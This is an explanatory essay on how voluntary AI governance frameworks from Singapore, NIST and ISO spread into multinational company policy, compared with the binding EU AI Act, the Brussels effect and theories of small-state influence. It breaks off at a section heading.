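# How voluntary national AI frameworks spread through multinational corporate policy

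## The frameworks and what it means for a company to adopt one

Large companies cite guidance on artificial intelligence (AI) from governments and standards bodies even though no company has to follow it. In May 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which oversees the country's telecoms and media industries, updated its guidance on AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with some independence. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which companies can ignore without being fined, includes case studies from OCBC, a Singaporean bank, and Workday, an American company that sells software to personnel and finance departments. OCBC's case appears in the section on limiting an agent's risks in advance, and Workday's in the section on preparing the people who use agents.

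Soft law is the usual name for rules or guidance from a public or standards body that carry no legal penalty of their own. Most AI policy takes this form. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) cites a database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that tracks well over a thousand national and international AI policy initiatives, the great majority of which are not binding. Singapore, the United States and the international standards bodies have each produced a prominent voluntary framework. The European Union's AI Act is a binding law and the natural comparison for these frameworks.

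### Singapore's Model Framework and AI Verify

Singapore released the first edition of its Model AI Governance Framework (the Model Framework) on 23 January 2019 at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and the second edition at the same event a year later. The cover lists the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) as the issuer. Singaporean law designates IMDA as the PDPC, so both names refer to the same body. PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) describes itself as "living and voluntary" and addresses organisations that deploy AI at scale. It is not intended for firms that are only updating off-the-shelf software that now includes AI.

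The framework starts from two principles: decisions that involve AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and AI should be human-centric. The PDPC did not want to add to the world's stock of principles. It set out to turn existing ones into practices, in four areas:

- internal governance, meaning who in the company answers for AI and its risks
- the level of human involvement in decisions
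- operations, from the choice of data to the upkeep of models
- communication with customers and other stakeholders

A company decides how much to involve humans by weighing how likely and severe the harm would be, whether it could be reversed, and what is feasible in practice. An automated medical diagnosis calls for more human involvement than a product recommendation. A companion guide lets a company assess its own practices against the framework.

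The PDPC left a good deal open. Its method for human involvement helps a company set its own appetite for risk, with no outside limit. The second edition reserves algorithm audits for when a regulator requests one as part of a forensic investigation. Companies that follow the framework must still comply with existing law. The PDPC does offer a modest first reason to adopt it, since doing so helps a company demonstrate that it handles data accountably, for instance under Singapore's data protection act.

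The AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) is one of two later versions in the series and covers systems that produce text, images and other media. Its nine dimensions include incident reporting, security, labelling AI-made content and safety research. It is written for policymakers, industry, researchers and the public, and also covers copyright, insurance and cooperation between national safety institutes. Much of it is therefore an agenda for a whole industry and its regulators, which a single company could not copy into a manual. Companies can more easily use the parts on disclosing basic safety measures, on the model of food labels, and on third-party testing, which the Foundation regards as a complement to a company's own testing.

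The framework for AI agents is narrower and more concrete. According to Baker McKenzie's law firm note *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), IMDA first issued it in January 2026 and published version 1.5 on 20 May after feedback from more than 60 companies. It is for organisations that deploy agents they have built or bought. IMDA advises them to restrict an agent's tools and access at the planning stage and to require human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as deleting a database. It also advises them to test before release whether the agent completes tasks accurately, follows policy and uses its tools properly, and then to roll it out gradually and keep monitoring it. One addition in version 1.5 deals with automation bias, people's tendency to approve what a machine proposes without checking it. IMDA suggests monitoring how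 often human reviewers override the agent and how fast they respond.

AI Verify is the testing side of Singapore's work. IMDA and the PDPC launched it as a pilot on 25 May 2022, released the software as open source in June 2023 and extended the testing framework to generative AI in May 2025. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* lists desired outcomes for each of 11 principles, processes for achieving those outcomes, and the evidence that would document each process. It has 106 process checks, including 17 for safety, 15 for transparency and only one for explainability. In one transparency check, the outcome is that users receive the information they need about the system, the process is to write a policy on communication with consumers, and the evidence is the policy document. This kind of check establishes that a document exists, while separate software tools run technical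 tests on the model.

AI Verify gives a company a report on its system, with "no pass or fail", according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023). The company makes claims about its system and uses the tests to support them. But according to the Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a voluntary Starter Kit for applications built on language models now includes guidance on checking results against thresholds, and a new programme accredits firms that test AI for others. Accreditation lasts 12 months and concerns the testing firm's competence. It does not cover later changes to a system or continued monitoring, so it gives customers little information about the product.

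### The NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, released its AI Risk Management Framework (the NIST AI RMF) on 26 January 2023. Congress had ordered the work in a 2020 law. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) is for organisations of any size, in any sector, that design, develop, deploy or use AI, and NIST intends it to be voluntary. Its core has four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and culture, and applies at every stage. The other three apply to particular systems. Map covers working out the context and what could go wrong, Measure covers assessing and tracking those risks, and Manage covers deciding what to do about them.

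Each function divides into categories and subcategories that describe results for the company to achieve. NIST also names the qualities of a trustworthy system, such as reliability, safety, security, privacy and fairness. The company decides how to achieve these results and how much risk to tolerate.

NIST added a Generative AI Profile on 26 July 2024. It identifies 12 risks that generative AI creates or worsens and, by Dhiman's count, suggests more than two hundred actions, each tied to one of the four functions. A company writing rules would probably find the profile easier to work from than the framework itself, since suggested actions are easier to turn into instructions than general outcomes are.

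NIST is revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In August 2026 NIST still described the revised version as in progress, so version 1.0 remains the text to cite. None of the three deletions affects the four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. If NIST makes no other changes, a company that has organised its rules around those functions will have little to rewrite, though the list of harms it looks for may get shorter. NIST is also working on a profile for critical infrastructure, and its *AI Risk Management Framework* page announces a concept note for it from April 2026.

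The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation plans its use of AI, checks the results and corrects problems. The structure will be familiar to companies certified under ISO/IEC 27001, the older standard for information security. According to Dhiman, an annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives. A control is a rule or check, such as a required sign-off, that a company can assign to someone and audit. The organisation must also assess its risks and, where a system could seriously affect people or society, carry out an impact assessment.

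Unlike the Singaporean and American texts, the standard offers a certificate. An accredited body audits the company, the certificate typically lasts three years, and auditors return every year in between. They examine the company's processes and do not approve particular products. The standard also does not define what counts as an unacceptable risk. Dhiman notes that this has to come from the context, from a contract or from law.

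### The EU AI Act as the binding comparison

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Companies that break it face fines. For larger companies, as the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* page explains, the ceiling is a percentage of worldwide turnover or a set amount, whichever is higher. The law sorts uses of AI into four tiers, which the European Commission illustrates with examples:

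- Unacceptable risk: the Act bans nine practices outright, among them social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.
- High risk: this tier includes software that ranks job applicants, credit scoring, exam scoring, and safety components in products or infrastructure. A provider must meet a list of duties before selling such a system.
- Transparency risk: people must learn that they are talking to a chatbot, and providers must make AI-generated content identifiable.
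- Minimal or no risk: spam filters, AI in video games and most other systems carry no new duties.

The duties for high-risk systems overlap substantially with the voluntary frameworks. A provider must assess and reduce risks, use good data, log the system's activity, write documentation that authorities can check, inform the businesses that deploy the system, arrange for human oversight, and reach a high level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Separate rules apply to general-purpose AI models, the large models that others build products on, and are stricter for models that may pose systemic risks.

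According to the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, the EU AI Act covers any provider that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also covers providers and deployers outside the EU when someone uses the system's output there. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. The law firm guide Cooley's *EU AI Act* repeats the Commission's example of a bank that buys a CV-screening tool from another company. If a Singaporean bank ran such a tool at its head office to choose staff for a branch in Paris, being based outside the EU would not exempt it from the Act.

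The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to begin on 2 August 2026, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Many guides still give the old date. The regulation, an amending law of 8 July 2026, took effect on 27 July. The new timetable is as follows.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans; a duty to promote staff's understanding of AI |
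| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency; EU enforcement powers over general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; older generative systems must mark their output |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and education |
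| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys |

Even after these dates, a high-risk system that was lawfully on the market before its own date is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

Because of the postponement, no company is yet under the Act's high-risk duties in December 2026. A multinational that already tests its recruitment software for bias may be preparing for 2027, following a voluntary framework, or obeying an older discrimination law, and an observer cannot tell which from the testing alone.

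### Five things called adoption

Saying that a company "has adopted" a framework can refer to at least five different acts. They are listed here from the weakest to the strongest evidence that the framework has reached the company's actual work.

1. The company cites the framework. It names the text in a policy, an annual report or a case study. This costs almost nothing, and the reader has only the company's word for what lies behind it. The OCBC and Workday case studies are a richer form of citation, since they describe practices.
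2. The company maps its existing rules to the framework, usually in a crosswalk, a table that matches the provisions of one document to those of another. Someone has now read both texts closely. The company may still have changed nothing.
3. The company writes the framework into an internal standard that binds its staff. IMDA's advice on human approval might become a rule that no agent may make a payment above a certain sum until a named manager agrees. There is now something for an employee to break.
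4. The company tests products against the framework. A result exists for a particular system on a particular date, and the result could have been bad.
5. An outsider certifies or audits the company. Someone who did not write the rules has looked at whether the company follows them, and can withhold approval.

A company can include any of these instruments in a policy or an internal standard, but the other steps available depend on the instrument. AI Verify is made for testing, which a company can do alone or with an outside tester. A company can also be certified to ISO/IEC 42001. NIST offers no certification for its framework, so a vendor that advertises itself as "NIST AI RMF certified" must be relying on a private scheme.

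Mappings between frameworks make it harder to measure each one's influence. The AI Verify Foundation has mapped its testing framework to ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI RMF, so one round of checks can support a company's claims about all three. This is efficient for the company, but a policy document that names three frameworks may reflect only one piece of work, and the names do not show which text the company's staff consulted.

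### A ladder of safety content

A company can thoroughly adopt a weak framework, so the framework's safety content matters as well as the form of adoption. Safety content means the parts that require someone to find, test, limit or stop a harmful AI system, as distinct from general principles. It can also be ranked, as in the case of a company that uses AI to screen job applicants.

1. Principle: the company's AI should treat applicants fairly.
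2. Assigned responsibility: the head of recruitment answers for the screening tool.
3. Required assessment or test: before release, staff compare the tool's rejection rates for men and women.
4. A threshold that stops deployment: if the rates differ by more than a set margin, the company does not release the tool.
5. Outside verification: an independent assessor repeats the comparison or checks how the company did it.

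Moving from a test to a threshold is the step most likely to cost a company money. A company that only runs tests can file the results and launch on schedule, but once it sets a threshold, a bad result delays the product unless someone is willing to break or change the rule.

All the instruments contain principles and provisions for clear responsibilities, so the table covers only the upper three rungs. In the voluntary texts, "required" means only that a company should do something if it chooses to follow the text.

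| Instrument | Assessment or test | Threshold that stops deployment | Outside verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Framework (2020) | Risk assessment and self-assessment, advised | Company sets its own | Algorithm audit only if a regulator asks |
| Version for generative AI (2024) | Safety evaluation, advised | No fixed limit | Third-party testing, encouraged |
| Version for AI agents (2026) | Tests before release, advised | Human approval can stop single actions; company decides on release | Not among its four areas |
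| AI Verify | 106 process checks plus technical tests | No pass mark in the original design; Starter Kit helps check thresholds | Optional |
| NIST AI RMF | Map and Measure functions, advised | Company sets its own | No NIST certificate |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Risk and impact assessment, needed for the certificate | Company sets its own | Yes, of the management system |
| EU AI Act | Mandatory for high-risk systems from December 2027 | Bans; no lawful sale until the provider meets the duties | Only for some systems |

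ISO/IEC 42001 has the firmest outside verification of the voluntary texts, but it sets no threshold of its own. An auditor can therefore confirm that a company assesses its systems properly even if no one has decided what result would be unacceptable. A certified company may well have strict limits, but the certificate does not show whether it does.

The EU AI Act is the only instrument in the table under which a public authority, not the company, sets the limits. It requires less outside verification than its reputation suggests. Among the listed high-risk uses, the amending regulation provides for outside assessors only for biometric systems, such as remote identification by face. A provider of recruitment or credit-scoring software will therefore assess its own compliance even after December 2027, though the authorities can check its documents and fine it afterwards. For AI inside regulated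 products, the need for an outside assessor depends on the law for that product, and a manufacturer can sometimes rely on official technical standards instead.

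## The case that the largest market sets company rules

A multinational company usually prefers one set of AI rules to several, since each set needs its own tests, paperwork and trained staff. On one account, it finds the strictest rules among the markets it is unwilling to leave and applies them everywhere. The EU AI Act would then shape what companies do in Singapore or Texas, where it mostly has no legal force, and the voluntary frameworks would matter much less.

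The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect in a 2012 article and developed the theory in a 2020 book. Her best-known digital example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018. Many companies gave customers outside Europe similar privacy rights instead of building a second system. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) cites a count in which 58% of popular websites offered Americans both the right to have their data erased and the right to take it to another service.

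### Legal compulsion and voluntary extension

Writers use "Brussels effect" for several different things. The legal scholar Graham Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act: Will there be Brussels effect(s)?*, separates four of them:

1. EU law applies directly to a company abroad. The Singaporean bank hiring for its Paris branch is in this position.
2. Another country's legislature copies an EU law, and companies there have to obey the copy.
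3. Companies voluntarily extend EU rules to their operations elsewhere. The same bank would be doing this if it also used its EU-compliant procedure to hire in Singapore.
4. The EU gets its rules into international agreements or technical standards, which countries then write into their own laws and standards.

Voluntary extension is Bradford's main meaning, and this account depends on it. It is hard to observe because the other three can produce the same behaviour. A company that offers GDPR-style rights in Brazil, for example, may simply be obeying the Brazilian privacy law that the GDPR inspired.

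### Bradford's five conditions, applied to AI

Bradford's theory does not predict that every EU rule will spread. It sets five conditions, and AI meets some of them better than others.

The first is market size. The EU has about 450 million consumers. Siegmann and Anderljung's three estimates of its share of the world AI market range from 15% to 22%, which is probably too much for a large company to give up. But the strict duties cover only the high-risk part of that market, which the European Commission expected to be 5–15% of the AI systems on sale in the EU.

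The EU also needs regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise to write workable rules and the means to enforce them. Its record on privacy is mixed. Luxembourg's regulator fined Amazon €746 million in 2021, but in the same year the Irish Council for Civil Liberties reported that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland were unresolved. The Commission expected each member state to hire between 1 and 25 extra staff for the EU AI Act. Postponing the Act's high-risk duties also makes the EU's capacity to regulate AI look weaker than Bradford's theory requires.

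Third, the rules have to be stricter than those elsewhere, or they would not change what companies do in other markets. In *The Brussels Side-Effect*, Almada and Radu (2024) think the Act meets this condition for its bans, for the most capable general-purpose models and for many of its rules on high-risk systems. For most other systems, the Act requires little beyond disclosure, and some countries have proposed stricter rules for particular uses, such as recommending content online.

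The fourth condition is that the target of the rules cannot move out of reach. Consumers do not emigrate to buy cheaper software, and a provider that serves them cannot escape the Act by moving abroad. But as Almada and Radu point out, a provider whose system is on the high-risk list can avoid the Act's high-risk requirements by declaring that the system does not pose a high risk. The provider has to follow the Act's criteria, but no outsider has to confirm the decision.

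Even if all of this holds, a company could still sell one product in Europe and another everywhere else. Bradford's last condition is therefore that the product is indivisible, or at least too expensive to split. AI products differ from one another most on this point. Training a large general-purpose model costs so much that few companies would want to train a second one for Europe, whereas a notice telling people they are talking to a chatbot is easy to show in Europe and leave out elsewhere.

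### The company's choice as a cost comparison

Siegmann and Anderljung turn indivisibility into a comparison of costs. A company first decides whether the EU market is worth the cost of complying. If it stays, it has to pay for designing a compliant product anyway, so that cost drops out of the next decision, which is what to sell outside the EU. In simplified form, the company applies the EU rule worldwide when

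*D* + *F* > *L* + *V*

- *D* is the cost of developing and maintaining a second version.
- *F* is the cost of separate paperwork for that version and of meeting other countries' rules with it.
- *L* is the revenue the company loses outside the EU if customers there find the compliant version slower, dearer or less capable.
- *V* is the extra compliance cost that grows with the number of customers outside the EU, such as the pay of human reviewers.

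In an example with invented figures, a company sells CV-screening software to 1,000 employers outside the EU. Extending EU-level monitoring and human oversight to these customers would cost €2,000 a year each, or €2 million in total, and the company would lose €1 million a year in revenue to less careful rivals. Maintaining a separate version for them would cost €4 million a year in engineering and testing, plus €0.5 million in paperwork. The company therefore applies the EU rules worldwide, because a single version costs €3 million a year, which is €1.5 million less than maintaining two.

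Small changes to the example reverse the result:

| What changes | One version worldwide | Two versions | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €3 million | €4.5 million | One version |
| Staff can switch the EU features off, so a second version costs only €0.5 million to maintain | €3 million | €1 million | Two versions |
| Oversight costs €5,000 per customer | €6 million | €4.5 million | Two versions |
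| The company has 2,000 customers outside the EU | €6 million | €4.5 million | Two versions |
| Customers outside the EU like the compliant version, and revenue rises by €1 million | €1 million | €4.5 million | One version |

Having more customers outside the EU makes splitting more attractive because *L* and *V* grow with each customer, while the cost of a second version stays about the same. In this example, the two choices cost the same at 1,500 customers. A company that earns most of its money in Europe is therefore more likely to apply EU rules everywhere than one that earns only a small share there.

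The cost of a second version depends mainly on how early in development it splits from the first, a split Siegmann and Anderljung call forking. If a rule requires different training data, the fork comes early and the company has to train and test two models. If a filter or a notice on the finished product is enough, the fork comes late and the second version is cheap.

A study for the Commission estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000–330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. Because most of that cost is fixed and companies commonly have a risk management function already, Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies to use new risk procedures worldwide. If they are right, EU-style procedures should spread further through company policy than EU-style product features do.

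### What Siegmann and Anderljung forecast in 2022

The two researchers worked from the Commission's draft of April 2021, three years before the EU adopted the Act. They offered these forecasts tentatively:

| Area | Would companies follow EU rules worldwide? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, machinery and other regulated products | Likely, where the requirements are new | Makers of medical devices tend to sell one product globally, and repeating safety studies for a second is expensive |
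| General-purpose models | Likely for some | Training a second model is costly, but much depended on the final law |
| Hiring, firing and allocating work | Plausible | Bad publicity favours strict rules, while regional differences favour separate systems |
| Remote biometric identification and legal software | Perhaps | Customers may treat EU compliance as a sign of quality |
| Notices on chatbots and AI-made content | Likely for some | They are cheap to extend, but also cheap to leave out |
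| Credit scoring, education, infrastructure and policing | Probably not | Markets are national or regional |
| Banned practices | Mostly not | A company can keep the product out of the EU and sell it elsewhere |

They thought the effect would be strongest among large American technology companies with high-risk systems. They expected little effect in China, where the dominant companies mostly sell at home and those that sell abroad tend to have separate products already. They were most confident about the duties on risk management, record-keeping, documentation, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They were less sure about the data rules, because a strict reading might require European training data and force companies to build separate systems.

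It is too early to judge most of this because the high-risk duties have not yet taken effect. The first real test will probably be general-purpose models, whose providers already have duties and can use an EU Code of Practice to show that they meet them. The draft had no rules for such models, but Siegmann and Anderljung foresaw that legislators might add them. They also expected the EU to have a first-mover advantage, because companies that have paid to comply with its rules are likely to keep following them when other countries legislate. The postponement has weakened that advantage for high-risk systems, since companies now have more time to build their procedures around something other than the EU's rules.

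### Objections and replies

Alex Engler expected a narrower effect in *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, published by the American think tank Brookings in June 2022. He thought the Act would change regulated products around the world, because factories save money by making one version, though foreign manufacturers and governments would influence the technical standards behind the law. In services such as recruitment, he expected a strong effect only on international platforms. LinkedIn's algorithms learn from a network of users that crosses borders, so the company would find it hard to change them for Europe alone. A developer that builds separate hiring models for individual employers would not have this problem. It might keep performance logs everywhere, because they are cheap and useful, but carry out careful testing and human oversight only in the EU.

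A defender of the Brussels effect can accept nearly all of this, since the cost comparison gives much the same answers. But doing so concedes a lot on safety, because Engler expected companies to drop testing and oversight, which are more likely than record-keeping to stop a harmful system.

In *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, Crum (2025) doubts that the EU has a fixed standard to copy. Much of the AI Act consists of procedures under which companies assess their own risks, document their choices and often certify themselves, while other bodies work out the detailed standards. Crum expects regulators, including those in the EU, to watch each other's results and borrow what works, which political scientists call experimentalist governance. The EU's decision to amend the Act before its main duties took effect fits this view. Crum also thinks AI applications are easier to split by market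 than internet platforms, because users can swap one model for another and other firms adapt the models to specific needs.

Procedural rules can still spread through companies. A multinational has to turn a vague duty into a specific procedure for its European business, and it will often be cheaper to reuse that procedure elsewhere than to write another. Other offices would then follow the company's own reading of the law, which might be stricter or looser than a rival's. This is a weaker effect than the one Bradford describes. On splitting products, Almada and Radu note that most AI providers build on components or models from a few large suppliers, and a small firm cannot easily make a European version of a model it does not control. Both points may be right, because models may be hard to split while the applications built on them are much easier to split.

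Almada and Radu accept that parts of the Act will probably spread, but worry that its weaknesses will spread with them. The EU modelled the Act on product safety law, which treats risk as the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. This works well for a machine that might injure someone, but less well for harms to fundamental rights that are difficult to measure, or for practices whose small harms add up to a large one. Engineers also have to translate legal principles into software requirements, and may get them wrong. If companies and customers take EU compliance as proof that a system respects people's rights, they may stop looking for the harms that the requirements miss.

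It seems that a narrow standard could still be an improvement for companies that start with no AI rules, since many of them would not have looked for those harms anyway. That reasoning does not apply to a company that already has broader commitments and lets the EU checklist replace them.

Companies have also made EU-only versions before. Tesla used a software update to restrict its Autopilot driving system in Europe to comply with revised rules on driver assistance, and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation*, adds that companies can lobby against EU-style rules abroad if they find the rules too burdensome or can get round them with separate products. Bradford's theory predicts instead that multinationals will push other governments to match the rules these companies already follow.

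Separate versions have drawbacks beyond engineering costs, however. Customers and employees may object to a double standard. Siegmann and Anderljung also raise a legal risk. If a company's EU procedures reveal a fault, an American court may decide that the company had good reason to expect the same fault in its American product. They acknowledge that this risk could instead encourage a company to make its products so different that a fault in one would not be evidence of a fault in the other.

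### A survey of 40 companies

Much of the evidence for the Brussels effect comes from case studies of particular laws, but *Brussels Defect Instead of Brussels Effect* (Kullas, Küsters and Spiegelhalter, 2026) reports a survey of companies. The Centre for European Policy (cep), a German think tank, ran the survey with wvib, a network of industrial firms in south-west Germany, and 40 companies took part.

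The survey asked companies whether their products had to meet EU product requirements, in law or in practice, when sold outside the EU. 45% agreed completely and 27.5% agreed partly. Fewer agreed that their sites outside the EU had to follow EU manufacturing rules (17.5% completely and 40% partly). Some respondents explained that the parent company in the EU adopts the stricter rules first and then passes them on to its foreign sites, which closely resembles the mechanism in Bradford's theory.

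Only one item mentioned AI, and it combined AI with cybersecurity. Thirteen of the 40 companies said they almost always or frequently had to follow EU requirements in this area when manufacturing outside the EU. Nineteen said rarely or never, and eight did not know or did not answer.

Seventy percent of the companies considered having to meet EU product requirements abroad a disadvantage overall, mainly because of higher production costs, and only 7.5% considered it an advantage. Opinion on the manufacturing rules was more divided, with 42.5% calling them a disadvantage and 27.5% an advantage. Companies that see a rule as a disadvantage have a reason to stop following it abroad once they can make a second version cheaply enough.

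This is decent evidence that some European manufacturers carry EU rules abroad, but weak evidence about AI. The sample is small, and a German machine maker is in a very different position from an American software company. The wording "in law or in practice" covers both legal compulsion and voluntary extension, so the answers cannot show how many companies had a choice. Kullas and colleagues write that it is too early to judge the effect for AI. They found that more companies attributed the spread of EU product rules to the EU's influence on international standards (70%) than to the rules' strictness (50%). If AI follows the same pattern, EU requirements may reach companies through documents such as ISO/IEC 42001 as much as through the Act itself.

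### What this account predicts for voluntary frameworks

If the largest markets set company rules, a voluntary framework from a small market matters only where it fits the rules of the EU or the United States. Few companies would redesign a product for Singapore alone. The United States has no federal law comparable to the EU AI Act, but Siegmann and Anderljung cite an estimate that the United States and the EU together account for more than half of the world's AI spending. Ignoring what American customers and courts expect can therefore be expensive.

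A multinational would then use Singapore's guidance mainly to help meet its existing obligations. On this account, companies could adopt IMDA's advice to track how often human reviewers override an AI agent, since this gives them a practical way to show the human oversight that the Act will require for high-risk systems. The Model Framework's method for choosing how much to involve humans would have less influence. The EU has already decided that high-risk uses need oversight, so the method would mostly guide decisions about systems that the Act does not regulate.

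This explanation would be hard to defend if multinationals had adopted parts of Singapore's guidance outside Singapore before the EU or the United States asked for anything similar. It would also be hard to reconcile with a company following a Singaporean provision stricter than anything it faces in either market.

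## The case that a small state can lead by writing usable guidance first

Singapore's market is too small for it to copy the EU's method, and Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, said in May 2026 that the country "will not, and cannot" try to outspend the biggest spenders on AI (GovInsider, *In a two-horse AI race, not hitching a ride is the way forward*, 2026). Its officials argue instead that companies using AI need a text to work from, and that most would rather adapt one than write their own. A government that publishes practical guidance early may therefore see companies copy it without having to compel them.

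In *A closer look at Singapore's AI governance framework*, S. Iswaran, then the communications minister, told Roy Choudhury (2021) that the Model Framework was a ready-to-use tool for deploying AI responsibly. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?*, the deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, describes "an elaborate code of conduct" combined with "very light touch" regulation. On this view, it helps that the guidance is voluntary, because companies can take the parts they find useful and officials can revise the text quickly. IMDA released version 1.5 of its framework for AI agents only four months after the first version.

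### Theories of small-state influence

Political scientists used to define small states by what they lack, such as population, territory and soldiers. Long (2017), in *Small States, Great Power?*, starts instead from Robert Dahl's definition of power, under which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Nothing in that definition requires A to be large. Long identifies three kinds of power that small states rely on:

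- Particular-intrinsic power comes from something the state itself has, such as Qatar's gas, Panama's canal or Cuba's medical expertise.
- Derivative power comes from a relationship with a great power, which the small state persuades to act in its interest.
- Collective power comes from relationships with other smaller states, often inside international organisations.

Expertise in a niche belongs to the first kind. A small state cannot follow every subject, but it can care and know more about a few than a great power with worldwide concerns does. Long cites Diana Panke's finding that small states gain influence in negotiations by concentrating their expertise on the institutions that matter most to them.

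Christine Ingebritsen's *Norm Entrepreneurs* (2002) adds persuasion to the ways a small state can lead. A norm entrepreneur tries to convince others that a new standard of behaviour is right. Ingebritsen argues that the Nordic countries, though militarily weak and economically dependent, deliberately did this on the environment, conflict resolution and aid by offering other states a different model. The parallel with Singapore is imperfect. According to Long, the Nordic countries' reputation rests partly on how others see their societies and foreign policies. Singapore, however, is promoting practices that it does not legally require of companies at home.

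The third idea is brokerage. A broker connects groups that have weak ties with each other, and *Brokering change* (Goddard, 2009) relates the success of political entrepreneurs to their networks. Singapore has good relations with governments that are on poor terms with one another. The most careful sympathetic account of its policy, *Governing intelligence* (Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde, 2025), suggests that soft law helps a small importer of technology avoid clashing with the different rules of the United States, the EU and China. An opinion article in Asia Times compares Singapore to Switzerland, which became a centre of global finance by convincing other people that their capital was safe there.

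These theories mostly explain how states influence other states. To shape corporate policy, Singapore's guidance also has to get into companies' own rules, which could happen in several ways.

### Five routes into company policy

The simplest way for a small state to lead is to publish first. Allen and colleagues cite a study which found that by 2016 no company and only one country, the United States, had issued an official document on AI governance. By 2023 another study had counted more than 200 sets of guidelines. Singapore published the Model Framework in January 2019, four years before NIST released its own framework. Publishing early matters only if companies wrote their rules during that gap and then found them expensive to change. But a company that has borrowed voluntary advice has usually spent less than one that has redesigned its products to comply with a law, so it can switch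 more easily when a larger power publishes something.

An early text also comes out when people know least about the technology. A discussion published by the technology conference Asia Tech x Singapore calls this the Collingridge dilemma: new technologies are easy to regulate at first, but by the time their problems are clear, regulating them has become hard. This is less of a problem for guidance than for law because officials can easily rewrite guidance. However, each rewrite also gives companies an occasion to consider switching to someone else's text.

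Free testing tools could have a more lasting effect. Two companies can interpret the same sentence about fairness differently, but if both run the same software, they use the measure of fairness its developers chose. Besides AI Verify, Singapore has the Veritas Toolkit, released in February 2022 by a consortium led by the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator. The toolkit began with a method for assessing fairness in financial models, and a 2023 version added ethics, accountability and transparency. The consortium included 31 financial institutions, many of them multinationals.

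This route works only if companies run the tools on products they use abroad and let the results affect their decisions. The companies with the widest reach probably need free tools least. Achim Granzen, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Roy Choudhury that global banks and technology companies were using the Model Framework to validate their own governance and risk frameworks. He said smaller organisations lacked the resources to apply it.

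Singapore also makes its texts compatible with those of larger powers, which makes them easier to use. Allen and colleagues explain that AI Verify sets no ethical standards of its own, and that its designers meant it to fit frameworks from the EU and the OECD as well as Singapore's. IMDA and NIST have also jointly mapped their frameworks to each other. In *Usually a price taker, Singapore forges ahead in global AI race*, Siew (2025) argues that alignment with NIST keeps Singapore in touch with the largest markets and may let it influence them with lessons from adopting AI early.

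Singapore has that influence only if its work also affects NIST or the companies that use NIST's text. For example, NIST might revise a provision because of Singapore's experience, or a company working mainly from NIST's text might turn to Singapore's for details that NIST leaves open. This would be what Long calls derivative power. Its effects can be large because a great power amplifies them, but they tend to be limited to particular issues, and the small state loses some control over the outcome.

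A small state's guidance can spread abroad through the regional headquarters it hosts, without any action by other governments. Suppose a bank's compliance staff for Asia work in Singapore, deal regularly with IMDA and MAS, and write the rules for branches in Jakarta and Bangkok. Singaporean guidance could then reach those branches even if Indonesia and Thailand had published nothing. But the regional office would need the authority to write its own rules. If it only passes on a policy from New York or Frankfurt, hosting it gives Singapore little influence over the branches.

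Singapore also has to keep the multinationals it hosts. Asia Tech x Singapore describes small jurisdictions as wary of overregulating and driving innovation elsewhere, and IMDA is responsible for both developing and regulating the industry. Singapore can probably recommend risk assessments and clear responsibilities without driving companies away. Setting a fixed threshold that stopped products from launching would be riskier, but that kind of provision is the most likely to keep a harmful system off the market.

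Finally, Singapore can exercise collective power by convening other states. It took a leading part in the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, which the Association of Southeast Asian Nations published in 2024. RSIS (2025), a Singaporean school of international studies, describes small states as "honest brokers" in AI governance and gives other examples, including an *AI Playbook for Small States* that Singapore launched with Rwanda. These texts would affect companies only if other governments used them in their own guidance or purchasing and companies then followed. The ASEAN guide is voluntary, so both governments and companies can ignore it.

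A state that convenes a forum can have more influence if the forum produces something companies want to hold, such as a certification. In data protection, Singapore is deputy chair of a forum that announced a privacy certification in 2025 to help companies move data among nine economies. For AI, the nearest equivalent is Singapore's work on the international committee responsible for AI standards. If Singaporean experts got a clause into a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, it could reach companies that have never heard of the Model Framework, but its origin would be very hard to trace.

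### Hagemann's argument about soft power

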